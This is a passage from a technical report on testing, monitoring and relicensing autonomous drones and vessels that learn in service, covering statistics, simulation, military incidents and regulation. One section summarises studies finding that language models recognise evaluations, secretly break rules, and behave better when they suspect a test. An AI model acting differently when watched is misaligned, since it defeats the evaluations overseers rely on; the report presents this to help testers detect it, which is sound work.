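The last figure is far higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from the start because the assessor's prior is different. She was 90 percent confident that the old version met a very strict target, but she believes only that the new version is probably no worse. If the developer repeats the original verification on the new version and can justify 90 percent confidence in it directly, 69 million miles will be enough. After a major change to a learning system, it can therefore make sense to renew the proofs and safety analysis instead of relying on a long record from before the change.

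A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the testing that the new one needs. Zhao and colleagues explain that such a record fits best with an exceptionally safe old version. As the record grows, the conservative calculation gives more weight to the possibility that the old version was close to perfect and the new one is worse.

### Simulation, rare events and searches for failure

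Simulators make large numbers of trials practical. According to Zhao and colleagues, by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation. A team could save the drone's parameters every month and run 2,995 simulated approaches overnight with each saved planner. This would give a failure rate for the simulated drone, which may differ from the real drone's. Assessors can also include failure-free simulated flights in the prior, so that they need fewer real flights to reach the same confidence.

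Even simulated testing is inefficient when failures are rare, because most flights are uneventful. Suppose the drone meets strong gusts on 1 flight in 1,000, hits a pole on 1 in 50 of those flights, and never crashes otherwise. It crashes on average once in 50,000 flights, so 10,000 ordinary simulated flights would probably include no crashes.

Testers can use importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then adjusting the crash rate to compensate. If 5,000 of the 10,000 simulated flights have strong gusts, about 100 of them will end in a crash. The gusts are 500 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. That makes 0.2 crashes in 10,000 flights, or 1 in 50,000, which is the correct rate. In a related technique, the cross-entropy method, software uses early results to decide which conditions to sample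 more heavily.

The correction is accurate only if the figure for how often gusts occur is accurate. If gusts actually occur on 1 flight in 100, the drone crashes once in 5,000 flights and the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. Salako and Muhammad report that researchers have applied both techniques to complete driverless systems, but that such approaches typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified priors.

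Adversarial search, the approach of the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, finds faults but doesn't measure how often they occur. It may find in an hour a fault that random flights would take years to reveal, and one confirmed collision refutes a claim that the drone never hits poles. But finding 40 collisions in 1,000 situations doesn't mean the drone's failure rate is 4 percent. The software chose those situations because they were difficult, and a better search would have found more collisions with the same drone. For the same reason, a search that finds no collisions doesn't count as 1,000 clean trials under the zero-failure rule.

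To estimate a failure rate from a discovered fault, testers need to know how often the triggering situation occurs and how often the drone fails in it. Suppose the search finds that the drone hits thin poles when the sun is directly behind them, and field records show that the sun is in that position on 1 approach in 2,000. The testers then simulate 1,000 randomly chosen approaches in that situation, and the drone hits the pole on 300. This fault alone would cause a collision about once in 6,700 approaches. The total rate could be higher, because the search may have missed other faults. If the planner later learns an evening route that heads west into the low sun more often, the situation will become more common, and the testers will have to measure its frequency again.

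## Why prototype results may not hold in operation

Besides flying new routes, a prototype goes through many other changes when it enters service:

| What changes | During prototype tests | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One hand-built drone with a fast computer | 200 factory-built drones with a cheaper, slower one |
| Sensors | A clean, newly calibrated camera | A scratched lens, or a replacement from another supplier |
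| Surroundings | A range with 20 surveyed poles | Towns that nobody has surveyed |
| Adversaries | A colleague who follows a script | People who keep trying tricks until one works |
| Communications | A clear radio link | Hills and jamming |
| Operators | The engineers who built the drone | Tired crews with two weeks of training |
| The drone's own experience | 50 flights over the range | 1,000 flights elsewhere, different for each drone |

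Even a routine hardware change can affect performance. Engineers often shrink a neural network to fit a smaller computer, for example by rounding its parameters, and the rounded version may miss poles that the original detected. If the smaller computer also takes half a second longer to process each picture, a drone flying at 15 meters per second will travel another 7.5 meters before it reacts.

Adversaries who adapt are hard to reproduce on a test range. Tate and colleagues call uncertainty static when the world doesn't react to the system, dynamic when people react in predictable ways, and evolutionary when they change their behavior over time. Testers can easily set up a closed road or a driver who always hides under the nearest tree, but they can rarely supply an opponent who has watched a drone for six months and worked out what it can't see.

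A drone that doesn't learn in service avoids only the last change in the table.

### The same drone on a different mix of missions

Testers can allow for some of these changes by keeping a separate success rate for each operating context. Let f_c be the share of missions that take place in context c, and s_c the drone's success rate there. The shares together make up the operational profile, and the overall success rate is

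S = Σ f_c × s_c

Suppose the drone succeeds on 99 percent of missions in clear scenes and 80 percent in cluttered ones. Testers fly mostly over open ground, but users need the drone mostly in towns and woods:

| | Clear scenes | Cluttered scenes | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90 percent | 10 percent | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 97.1 percent |
| Service | 40 percent | 60 percent | 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 87.6 percent |

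The drone now fails on 12.4 percent of missions instead of 2.9 percent, even though the drone itself has not become worse. Testers who recorded only the overall success rate of 97.1 percent could not have predicted the increase.

If the drone will also fly in snow, which nobody tested, testers can only put bounds on its overall success rate. Suppose 10 percent of missions are in snow and the rest keep their 40/60 split. The overall rate is then 78.8 percent (0.9 × 87.6) if the drone fails every mission in snow, and 88.8 percent if it succeeds in all of them. More test flights in clear weather won't narrow that range. Testers can fly the drone in snow, or the authority can leave snow out of the license.

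A test mix of scenes that doesn't match service can also lead a sponsor to buy the wrong drone. Suppose a rival prototype succeeds on 97 percent of missions in clear scenes and 90 percent in cluttered ones. On the test mix it scores 96.3 percent, which is lower than the first drone's score. In service it would score 92.8 percent, more than five points higher than the first drone.

Reweighting the results afterward makes them less precise. If the testers made 1,000 flights, only 100 of them were in clutter, so the 80 percent figure is uncertain. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1 point for the test mix but 4.7 points for the service mix. If they had flown 400 of those flights in clear scenes and the other 600 in clutter, the margin for the service mix would have been about 2 points.

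Nobody knows the operational profile of a new machine exactly. Testers can start with the mission logs of older drones and ask future users where they expect to fly. They can also report how far the profile could shift before the drone fails its requirement. This drone meets a 90 percent requirement as long as no more than about 47 percent of its missions are in clutter.

The contexts also have to be narrow enough. The 80 percent success rate in clutter might be an average of 98 percent among trees and 62 percent among buildings, from equal numbers of test flights. If all the clutter in service turns out to be buildings, overall success will be 76.8 percent, which is below the lower bound calculated for snow. Tate and colleagues suggest measuring how cohesive a system's performance is, meaning whether it stays fairly stable across a continuous range of conditions such as temperature or wind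 speed. In their view, a system that works 90 percent of the time but fails without any pattern is less dependable, because users can't tell when to avoid relying on it.

Learning can change both the success rates and the profile. If the planner learns to fly along tree lines for shelter from the wind, the share of its flights in clutter might rise from 60 to 80 percent. Its overall success rate would then fall to 83.8 percent unless it also got better at avoiding trees. Opponents can cause the same shift by hiding their vehicles in the woods.

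### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and distinguishes four sets of data:

| Data | Purpose | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To train the model | Yes |
| Validation | To check how well the model is learning and adjust the settings that control learning | Yes |
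| Test | To measure what the trained model can and can't do | Yes |
| Independent test | To measure operational performance, with realistic scenarios, faulty inputs and conditions missing from the training data | No |

Withholding the independent set from developers keeps them from tuning a model to it, even by accident. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a pole detector, each of which would find 90 percent of poles once in service, and tests them all on the same 500 pictures. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 92.5 percent by luck. On pictures the developer has never had, it will probably score about 90 percent.

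Withheld test data can still be unrepresentative. If nine-tenths of the withheld pictures show open ground, the detector's overall score will be as misleading as the drone's 97.1 percent. The manual therefore tells testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its examples include measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and checking whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in the operational environment. For the drone, one such combination would be a thin wire against a low sun. The manual does not prescribe a way to weight contexts by how often they occur.

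Testers must also work with program managers on contracts that give them access to the developer's training data, methods and models, including the trained parameters. Their plans must state when, how and how often models are trained, including during test events, and which tests to repeat afterward. They must identify how performance is changing and relate the changes to earlier tests. This would help with a drone that learned on the range, since its first and fiftieth flights would otherwise be averaged together. Once a system is in service, testers must support monitoring for shifts in its data and ways to restore an earlier version.

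But the manual as issued excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Both are to be added when test procedures mature. The drone's battery estimate could fall within the manual's scope, because the software learns by comparing predictions with measurements. The planner that stopped flying to the left of the ridge would probably fall outside it, because it learned from the results of its own choices. Elsewhere the manual requires testers to characterize unexpected behavior while a system "learns and changes its behavior", but it provides no procedures for reinforcement learning, one of the main ways machines learn in service.

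### When part of the test is simulated

The manual recommends that testers combine live flights with simulation. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test, both the people and the equipment are simulated. Combining them lets testers explore failures safely and create conditions too rare or dangerous to stage on a test range.

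For example, the drone could fly over an empty field while a computer adds trees to its camera images. The wind, motors and battery would be real, but hitting a simulated tree would not damage the drone. Testers could move a tree a meter and repeat the approach, or have a simulated truck block the landing site just as the battery ran low.

The same test could also give misleading results. Computer-generated trees don't make the air swirl, so the drone would hold its path better than it would in a real wood. If the pictures bypass the camera, the test also leaves out dirt, glare and some of the delay between light reaching the lens and the planner receiving a picture. A planner that keeps learning would also learn from these trees that flying behind a tree gives no shelter from the wind, and it would carry that lesson into service.

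Large numbers of simulated flights can hide such errors. Suppose the drone succeeds on 9,600 of 10,000 simulated missions in clutter and on 80 of 100 live ones. Pooling them gives 95.8 percent, which looks precise because it comes from 10,100 missions. But the live flights suggest the simulator overstates the success rate by about 16 percentage points. Testers should report the two rates separately, and repeat some live flights in the simulator under the same conditions to find the cause of the gap. A simulator can also understate the success rate, and the authority might then refuse to license a drone that qualifies.

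Tate and colleagues think simulation can help predict behavior between tested conditions (interpolation) and, in some circumstances, beyond them (extrapolation). If live and simulated flights agree at wind speeds of 2 and 6 meters per second, the simulator is probably reasonably accurate at 4. At 12 meters per second the motors may reach their limit, and testers couldn't tell from the earlier comparison whether the simulator models that correctly. The X-62A slightly exceeded its 4 g limit because of this type of difference between model and aircraft.

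Tate and colleagues also recommend keeping the model of the environment independent of the autonomy software. Testers could then run the March and June planners through the same simulated valley and attribute any difference in the results to the planner. According to the manual, testers must also track every version of the simulation's hardware and software and make clear which data are real.

### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

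In July 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats off the California coast. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another ran into its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans broke the story for Reuters that August, after obtaining videos of the collision and speaking to a dozen people familiar with the program. According to Dawn, a newspaper that carried the report, two sources verified the videos, and the boat's markings and the landscape matched other images.

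The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, another autonomous BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both incidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This is one anonymous account, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterward paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Jeans does not report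 that L3Harris's software caused either incident.

If the anonymous account is right, these were integration failures, like the mismatch between the pole detector and the planner. Nothing in the report suggests that the boats had learned anything dangerous. Testing each company's boat alone would not have shown how it behaved with another company's software and beside another company's boat. The program was also well past the single-prototype stage. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month.

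A different failure had occurred in May 2025, during an exercise with boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the defense company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, during an attempt to launch 30 boats, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes the same report, says "over a dozen" boats idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned that people could die unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said that the exercise was handled safely.

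Anduril replied that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. According to Chomsky's summary of the company's statement in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, several vessels had to be towed because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. The company is right that the exercise was meant to find such faults, but fixing this one afterward doesn't address the sailors' worry about the risk during the test itself.

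A dozen boats idling at once are a hazard to the other vessels in an exercise, even though idling is a sensible fallback for one boat on empty water. The July collision showed the danger of one boat stopping while another keeps moving. A monitor that makes a drone hover when in doubt has the same weakness, so testers need to try the fallback in traffic, with several machines using it at once.

The Navy has since moved on to larger vessels. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the Navy announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium unmanned vessels, at about $40 million each. Richards's *Prototype Warfare* describes sea trials of seven competing designs for this class. The Navy had asked for a vessel that can travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of about 8 feet, carrying up to 25 metric tons. That voyage takes 100 hours.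 By the rule for trials without a failure, completing it once without a breakdown would support only the claim that the vessel breaks down less often than about once every 33 hours.

Richards objects that a long voyage demonstrates a vessel's engineering but shows little about how the Navy would use it. He argues that the Navy must repeatedly sail the vessel alongside destroyers and supply ships to learn how commanders would employ it when communications get worse, and whether it asked for the right vessel. He distinguishes evaluation, which checks whether a prototype meets a requirement, from experimentation, which may show that the requirement should change. Those voyages with the fleet would also help the Navy determine what this report calls the operational profile.

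### Totals that hide the context

Anduril's aircraft have also had accidents in tests and training. Chomsky reports that an Altius drone fell 2.4 kilometers out of control over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and that another spiraled and crashed. In January 2025 a Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, fell during training near Hohenfels in Germany. The company said it had found the cause and tested a fix, and that soldiers later flew the Ghost X successfully in the same training.

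An Anduril spokesperson called the Altius crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the drone had logged more than 2,000 hours (DroneXL, 2025). But Reuters, in a report reposted by LexisNexis, could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad publicity was what happens when a company disrupts an industry.

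A list of crashes or a total of flight hours doesn't show how often a system will succeed in service. A company that tests its drones hard will have more crashes to report than one that flies them gently. A low overall failure rate can be just as misleading. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 2,000 test flights and 20 of them fail, which is 1 percent. Two of the failures occurred in 1,900 routine flights, and the other 18 occurred in 100 flights under jamming. A customer who expects jamming on half of its missions should plan for about 9 percent of all missions to fail.

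Anduril's statement includes better evidence about use, though it comes from the company. One Army brigade flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 sorties, and 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. The company says the brigade performed 300 percent more effectively against its training opponents than units without the aircraft. That comparison suggests having a Ghost X helps, but it doesn't show how often the aircraft fails or in what conditions.

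Ukraine was a harsher test of communications. Anduril says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war, when electronic warfare reduced the hit rates of many drones to between 10 and 15 percent. That figure isn't specific to Anduril's drones, and the company gives no matching rate from tests without jamming, so we can't calculate how far their performance fell. Anduril sent engineers to work beside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost as a result. It says the new version later met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of electronic warfare. This experience is the strongest part of Anduril's case for fielding early, because testing on a range had apparently not prepared the aircraft for that much jamming.

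### Operators as part of the tested system

Tate and colleagues use coactive design to work out what to test about a crew. Designers traditionally list the tasks in a job and assign each one to a person or a machine. In coactive design, they instead consider how the person and machine could best do each task together. For example, a person might identify an object through a distant robot's camera and then help the robot grip it with the right pressure.

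Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who developed the approach, named three conditions for this to work, and Tate and colleagues adopt them:

| Condition | Meaning | A possible test with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each partner can see and interpret what the other is doing | Hide a pole from the detector, and time how long the operator takes to notice that the drone hasn't reported it |
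| Predictability | Each partner can rely on what the other will do | Show the operator 50 maps, and count how often she correctly predicts the route |
| Directability | Each partner can influence what the other does | Order a turn during an approach, and measure how far the drone flies before it responds |

The conditions apply in both directions. A drone that asks for permission to land also needs a way to detect that the operator hasn't received the request. The towing accident showed that failures can also affect people who are not at the controls. The crew of a boat towing an autonomous vessel needs to know whether the vessel's engine can start, and to have a way to stop it.

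When the operator approves every route, the number of bad routes flown depends on both her and the planner:

| Crew and planner | Bad routes planned | Share of them the operator notices | Bad routes flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineers, one drone, March planner | 5 percent | 90 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Ordinary crew, five drones, March planner | 5 percent | 60 percent | 2 percent |
| Ordinary crew, five drones, June planner | 4 percent | 40 percent | 2.4 percent |

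The drone is the same in the top two rows, but bad routes are four times as common in the second because the crew is busier and checks them less well. The planner is better in June, and a test of the software alone would show that improvement. The team still does worse, because the crew learned to spot the March planner's mistakes and doesn't recognize the new ones.

Operators therefore need to be retested when the planner changes, and the test crews should resemble the real ones in training, workload and fatigue. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system is outside its expected performance limits. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. The manual also calls for quantitative measurements of operators' mental and physical state.

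Coactive design sets criteria for how people and machines should work together, but Tate and colleagues admit that it comes with no metrics and little guidance on how to evaluate the result. It also makes testing harder, because testers have to check every way a team can share a task. Tate and colleagues expect the gain in performance to justify the extra testing.

### AI models that recognize a test

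Test crews usually know that they are in a test and may pay more attention than they would in routine operation. Some AI models can recognize tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The models did better on transcripts in which an AI carried out tasks with tools than on ordinary conversations.

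*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents evidence that models can behave differently when they recognize a test. The researchers measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information. Special training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made them behave better. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

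These findings concern systems in which a large language model, or a similarly general model, interprets orders or plans missions. They don't apply to a planner that compares two energy estimates or a network that only marks poles in a picture, since neither represents being in a test. A simple learner could still behave differently on a test range if it had trained there and learned to associate orange range markers with a penalty for flying low. It might then fly low wherever the markers were missing.

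Testers can look for either problem by making tests harder to distinguish from service. They could remove the markers, use real orders from past missions, and score some ordinary flights without telling the crew or leaving any sign of it in the software's inputs. If a drone broke its altitude rule on 1 percent of 500 announced test flights and 6 percent of 500 similar unannounced ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The testers would still have to find out whether the software or the crew had behaved differently.

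## Renewing, narrowing or withdrawing a license after change

Even an unannounced test in realistic conditions covers only the version of the planner that flew that day. Because a drone that learns in service keeps changing, Tate and colleagues expect testers to repeat earlier tests after it has changed, to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. The authority then relicenses the new configuration for a wider or different range of missions and contexts. If the range would have to shrink, the operator may be able to reset the drone to its state when it first entered service.

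The cycle has five steps:

1. The drone and its crew record what happens on each flight.
2. Analysts check the records for drift, a gradual change in the drone, its surroundings or its results.
3. The authority decides whether the change is material, meaning large enough to undermine the reasons for granting the license.
4. If it is, testers repeat the tests that the change could affect.
5. The authority widens, keeps, narrows or withdraws the license, or has the operator restore an earlier version.

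Drones that don't learn also need the last three steps, because engineers upgrade them. Tate and colleagues describe a "double effort" whenever requirements change during development. Engineers first have to make the new design work, and then someone has to license it again, possibly with different limits.

### Recording flights and detecting drift

Analysts can look for drift in several records:

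| Record | Possible warning |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Strong gusts occur on one flight in 20 instead of one in 100 |
| Parameters | The drone's crosswind setting has moved from 2 to 1.6 |
| Decisions | The oracle marks down 6 percent of planned routes instead of 1 percent |
| Interventions | The operator or the run-time monitor overrules the planner twice as often |
| Results | The drone fails on 10 percent of missions instead of 5 percent |

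The first four can change before the drone starts failing more missions than usual. Tate and colleagues suggest that a growing mismatch between a drone's decisions and its oracles could trigger a "recall" of that drone.

Results are the most direct evidence, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose analysts review each drone's flights in blocks of 100 and raise an alarm if a block contains ten or more failures. A drone that still fails on 5 percent of missions will set off a false alarm in 2.8 percent of blocks. If its failure rate has doubled to 10 percent, the alarm will go off in 55 percent of blocks, giving analysts about an 80 percent chance of detecting the change within two blocks.

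In a fleet of 200 healthy drones, this rule would flag five or six every time each drone completed 100 flights. Grounding them all would waste good aircraft. After an alarm, analysts should therefore check the drone's logs and parameters to confirm a problem before anyone recalls it. A single collision, however, is enough to justify grounding a drone at once.

### Deciding whether a change is material

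A dependability case helps with this decision because it links each claim to the assumptions and evidence behind it. Zheng and colleagues suggest using these links to limit rechecking after an update. If a new component still meets its contract with neighboring components, testers may need to recheck only that component. If its interface has changed, several other claims may no longer hold.

For example, at 10 meters per second, the drone's current detector has a two-second delay and gives the planner exactly the 40 meters of warning it needs. A new detector with a 1.5-second delay would give it 45 meters, so testers could examine the detector and keep the existing evidence about the planner. A detector with a three-second delay would give it only 30 meters, which would undermine the whole collision argument even if the detector recognized more poles.

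Learning is harder to judge because each change can be tiny. In the earlier crosswind example, the drone's setting fell from 2 to 1.12 over 20 flights, although no single flight changed it by more than 0.1. A rule requiring a review after any change of 0.15 in one flight would never have applied, but a rule requiring a review once the setting was more than 0.3 from its licensed value would have applied after the fourth flight.

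Someone also has to choose the limit. The drone's designers could calculate how far the setting can move before the drone strays more than 2 meters from its path, the figure in the collision case. A large neural network has no single setting with such a clear meaning, and a small change in its parameters may have a large effect on one rare input. For a network, it is safer to judge whether a change is material by looking at behavior, for example by running a fixed set of simulated flights every week and comparing the routes.

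The Pentagon recently adopted a materiality rule for a different purpose, to field counter-drone weapons faster. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed the memorandum in September 2026. According to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk." Approvers must also issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, so the final wording may differ.

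A ban on repeat reviews unless a system has materially changed avoids duplicate work when the system is fixed. But if the system keeps learning, reviewers may need new tests to find out whether it has materially changed. If they have to prove the change before they can test, slow drift could continue unexamined. The ban would therefore have to exempt routine field records and simulated checks.

### Reviews by date and reviews by event

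An authority can review a license at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. Tate and colleagues leave all three options open. With fixed intervals, someone eventually looks at every drone, including those that have triggered no alarms. But a drone could get worse the day after its review and keep flying until the next one.

Suppose reviews take place every 1,000 flights, and a drone's success rate drops suddenly from 95 to 90 percent at a random point between two reviews. The drone will make 500 more flights on average before the next review, with about 25 extra failures. If analysts also use the rule of ten failures in 100 flights, and the drop comes at the start of a 100-flight block, the alarm will go off after about 180 flights on average, with about nine extra failures.

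An alarm, a collision, a new camera supplier, a move to different terrain or a change in enemy tactics could trigger a review. But event-based reviews work only if someone defines the event in advance and can detect it. If a drone can't detect wires, its logs won't record near misses with them. A scheduled review on a surveyed range with wires on the course could reveal the problem.

The two methods therefore work best together. The interval should be measured in flights as well as months, because a drone that flies ten times a day has more chances to learn than one in storage. The license should also expire if nobody completes the review. Otherwise, an overworked test office could leave the old license in force by not reviewing it.

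### What a retest costs

Suppose the March planner succeeds on 95 percent of missions, and testers want to know whether the June planner has fallen to 90 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The approximate number of trials of each version is

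n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The values z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a one-sided 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power. The result is 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 trials of each version. Smaller falls take many more:

| Fall in the success rate | Approximate trials of each version |
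|---|---|
| 95 to 85 percent | 110 |
| 95 to 90 percent | 340 |
| 95 to 93 percent | 1,740 |
| 95 to 94 percent | 6,420 |

A test range that can handle 20 flights a day, 250 days a year, can run 5,000 flights a year. Comparing the March and June planners in one operating context would take 680 flights, or 34 days, so the range could do about seven such comparisons a year. If the license included four contexts and the authority wanted the same assurance in each, comparing the planners in all four would take more than half of the year's flights.

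If each of 200 drones has learned something different, testing them all would take 68,000 flights, or more than 13 years on that range. Detecting an increase in collisions from 1 in 1,000 approaches to 2 in 1,000 would also take many trials, about 18,500 approaches with each version. This is another reason to base the collision claim on a monitor that does not change with the planner.

Testers can reduce the number of flights they need in several ways. If thousands of earlier flights in the same conditions have already established the March planner's 95 percent success rate, they need only about 150 flights with the June planner. In a simulator, they can also give both planners the same missions, so that luck in the choice of missions affects both equally. If the June planner fails and the March planner succeeds on 6 percent of all missions, and the reverse happens on 1 percent, testers can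 detect the fall with about 170 missions, each flown by both planners.

For a fleet, testers could start with the drones whose parameters have changed the most. This would be more likely to find a dangerous drone than testing a random sample of the same size, but it would not measure the fleet's average success rate. Tate and colleagues say that designing regression tests that save time and money is an important area for research.

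Each retest should also start every trial from the same saved copy of the planner and include some new missions, so that developers can't tune the planner to the old ones.

### Small losses that add up

Finding no significant fall doesn't show that the new planner is as good as the old one. Even with 340 trials of each version, one in five planners that had fallen to 90 percent would pass. More of them would pass a smaller test, so developers could improve their chances by flying fewer missions.

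An authority can avoid rewarding small tests by requiring a non-inferiority test, which must show that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. If both planners succeed on 95 percent of missions, about 235 trials of each give an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the loss is under 5 percentage points. A 2-point margin requires about 1,470 trials of each.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the margin. Suppose the authority accepts each new version if its success rate is at most 2 points below that of the version before:

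| Version | True success rate | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 percent | None | None |
| First change | 93 percent | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second change | 91 percent | 2 points | 4 points |
| Fifth change | 85 percent | 2 points | 10 points |
| Tenth change | 75 percent | 2 points | 20 points |

Each change is within the allowed margin, but together they make the drone fail five times as often. Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

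A fixed baseline prevents this. If the authority compares every version with the original and keeps the 2-point margin, the lowest acceptable rate is always 93 percent, so the second change would fail. The authority should fix a separate baseline for each operating context, because improvement over open ground could otherwise hide a decline among trees.

To use a fixed baseline, the authority has to keep a working copy of the original planner, hardware that can run it, and the missions it flew. If a later version reaches 97 percent and users come to depend on it, the authority can raise the baseline. It should lower the baseline only if it openly decides to accept more failures and records its reasons.

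### Choosing what to do with the license

A lower success rate in service doesn't always mean that learning has made the drone worse. Suppose the drone's success rate falls from 95 percent in March to 92 percent in June. Testers run both planners on simulated copies of both months' missions and get these results:

| | March missions | June missions |
|---|---|---|
| March planner | 95 percent | 85 percent |
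| June planner | 90 percent | 92 percent |

The June missions are harder, perhaps because the crews have moved into towns, and the planner has partly adapted to the new missions. Restoring the March planner would cut success on current missions from 92 to 85 percent. But the June planner has become worse at the old missions, so the authority shouldn't let crews use it on the old terrain again without further work. Field records alone would have shown only the fall in success from 95 to 92 percent.

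With results for each context, the authority can also narrow one part of a license while widening another. If the June planner dropped from 95 to 88 percent among trees but rose from 85 to 96 percent in strong wind over open ground, an authority that required 93 percent could stop licensing it among trees and start licensing it in strong wind over open ground. The authority would still have to check safety separately and test any combination of conditions it planned to add.

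Restoring an earlier version is quick if the operator has kept a copy, but the fix may not last. Resetting the drone that learned to avoid the left side of the ridge would make it fly on that side again, but after the next strong gust it could relearn to avoid it. To prevent this, engineers would have to fix the update rule or switch off learning. The March planner may also not suit the drone's June hardware if, for example, the battery has aged, and crews will have become used to the newer planner's routes. Testers should try the restored version in current conditions before it returns to full service.

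If one drone behaves badly and its logs show an unusual history, the operator can recall that drone and leave the rest flying. If the fault comes from the update rule, every drone has it, and the authority may have to withdraw the license for the whole fleet until engineers fix the rule. Department of Defense guidance cites a 2023 international declaration on military AI, endorsed by 58 countries, which calls for states to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. For systems that keep learning, the declaration also calls for processes such as monitoring to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.

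An authority should narrow a license on weaker evidence than it requires to widen one. Wrongly allowing a drone to fly among trees could injure someone, which is worse than the missions lost by wrongly forbidding it. But grounding drones can be dangerous if soldiers then have to do the reconnaissance on foot, so the authority should set a deadline for confirming or reversing an emergency restriction.

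### Four sets of rules for changing systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the stated methods. The legal basis for these plans dates from 2022, and the FDA finalized its guidance for AI software in December 2024.

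For example, a company might plan to retrain software that finds strokes in brain scans whenever hospitals adopt a new scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds 95 percent of strokes in a withheld set of scans. The guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ from one site to another, so in principle it covers learning in service. But a manufacturer can also use a plan to retrain software in its own laboratory and send tested versions to hospitals. A count of authorized plans would therefore show how many devices learn in service only if it separated the two kinds of plan.

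Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The Act doesn't specify how precise the description must be. An assessor could test "the crosswind setting will stay between 1 and 2" but not "the planner will improve with experience". The European Commission is responsible for practical guidance on substantial modification.

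The reconnaissance drone would be outside these rules because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 43 also doesn't apply directly to civil drones covered by the EU's aviation safety law. It is still a useful model because it allows systems to keep learning within limits that someone can examine beforehand.

Civil aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them, but not models that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and provides no ready way to approve an aircraft that learns in flight. Under existing US rules, a design change can count as minor only if it has no appreciable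 effect on characteristics such as reliability or operation. A planner that learned to fly different routes would have trouble meeting that condition.

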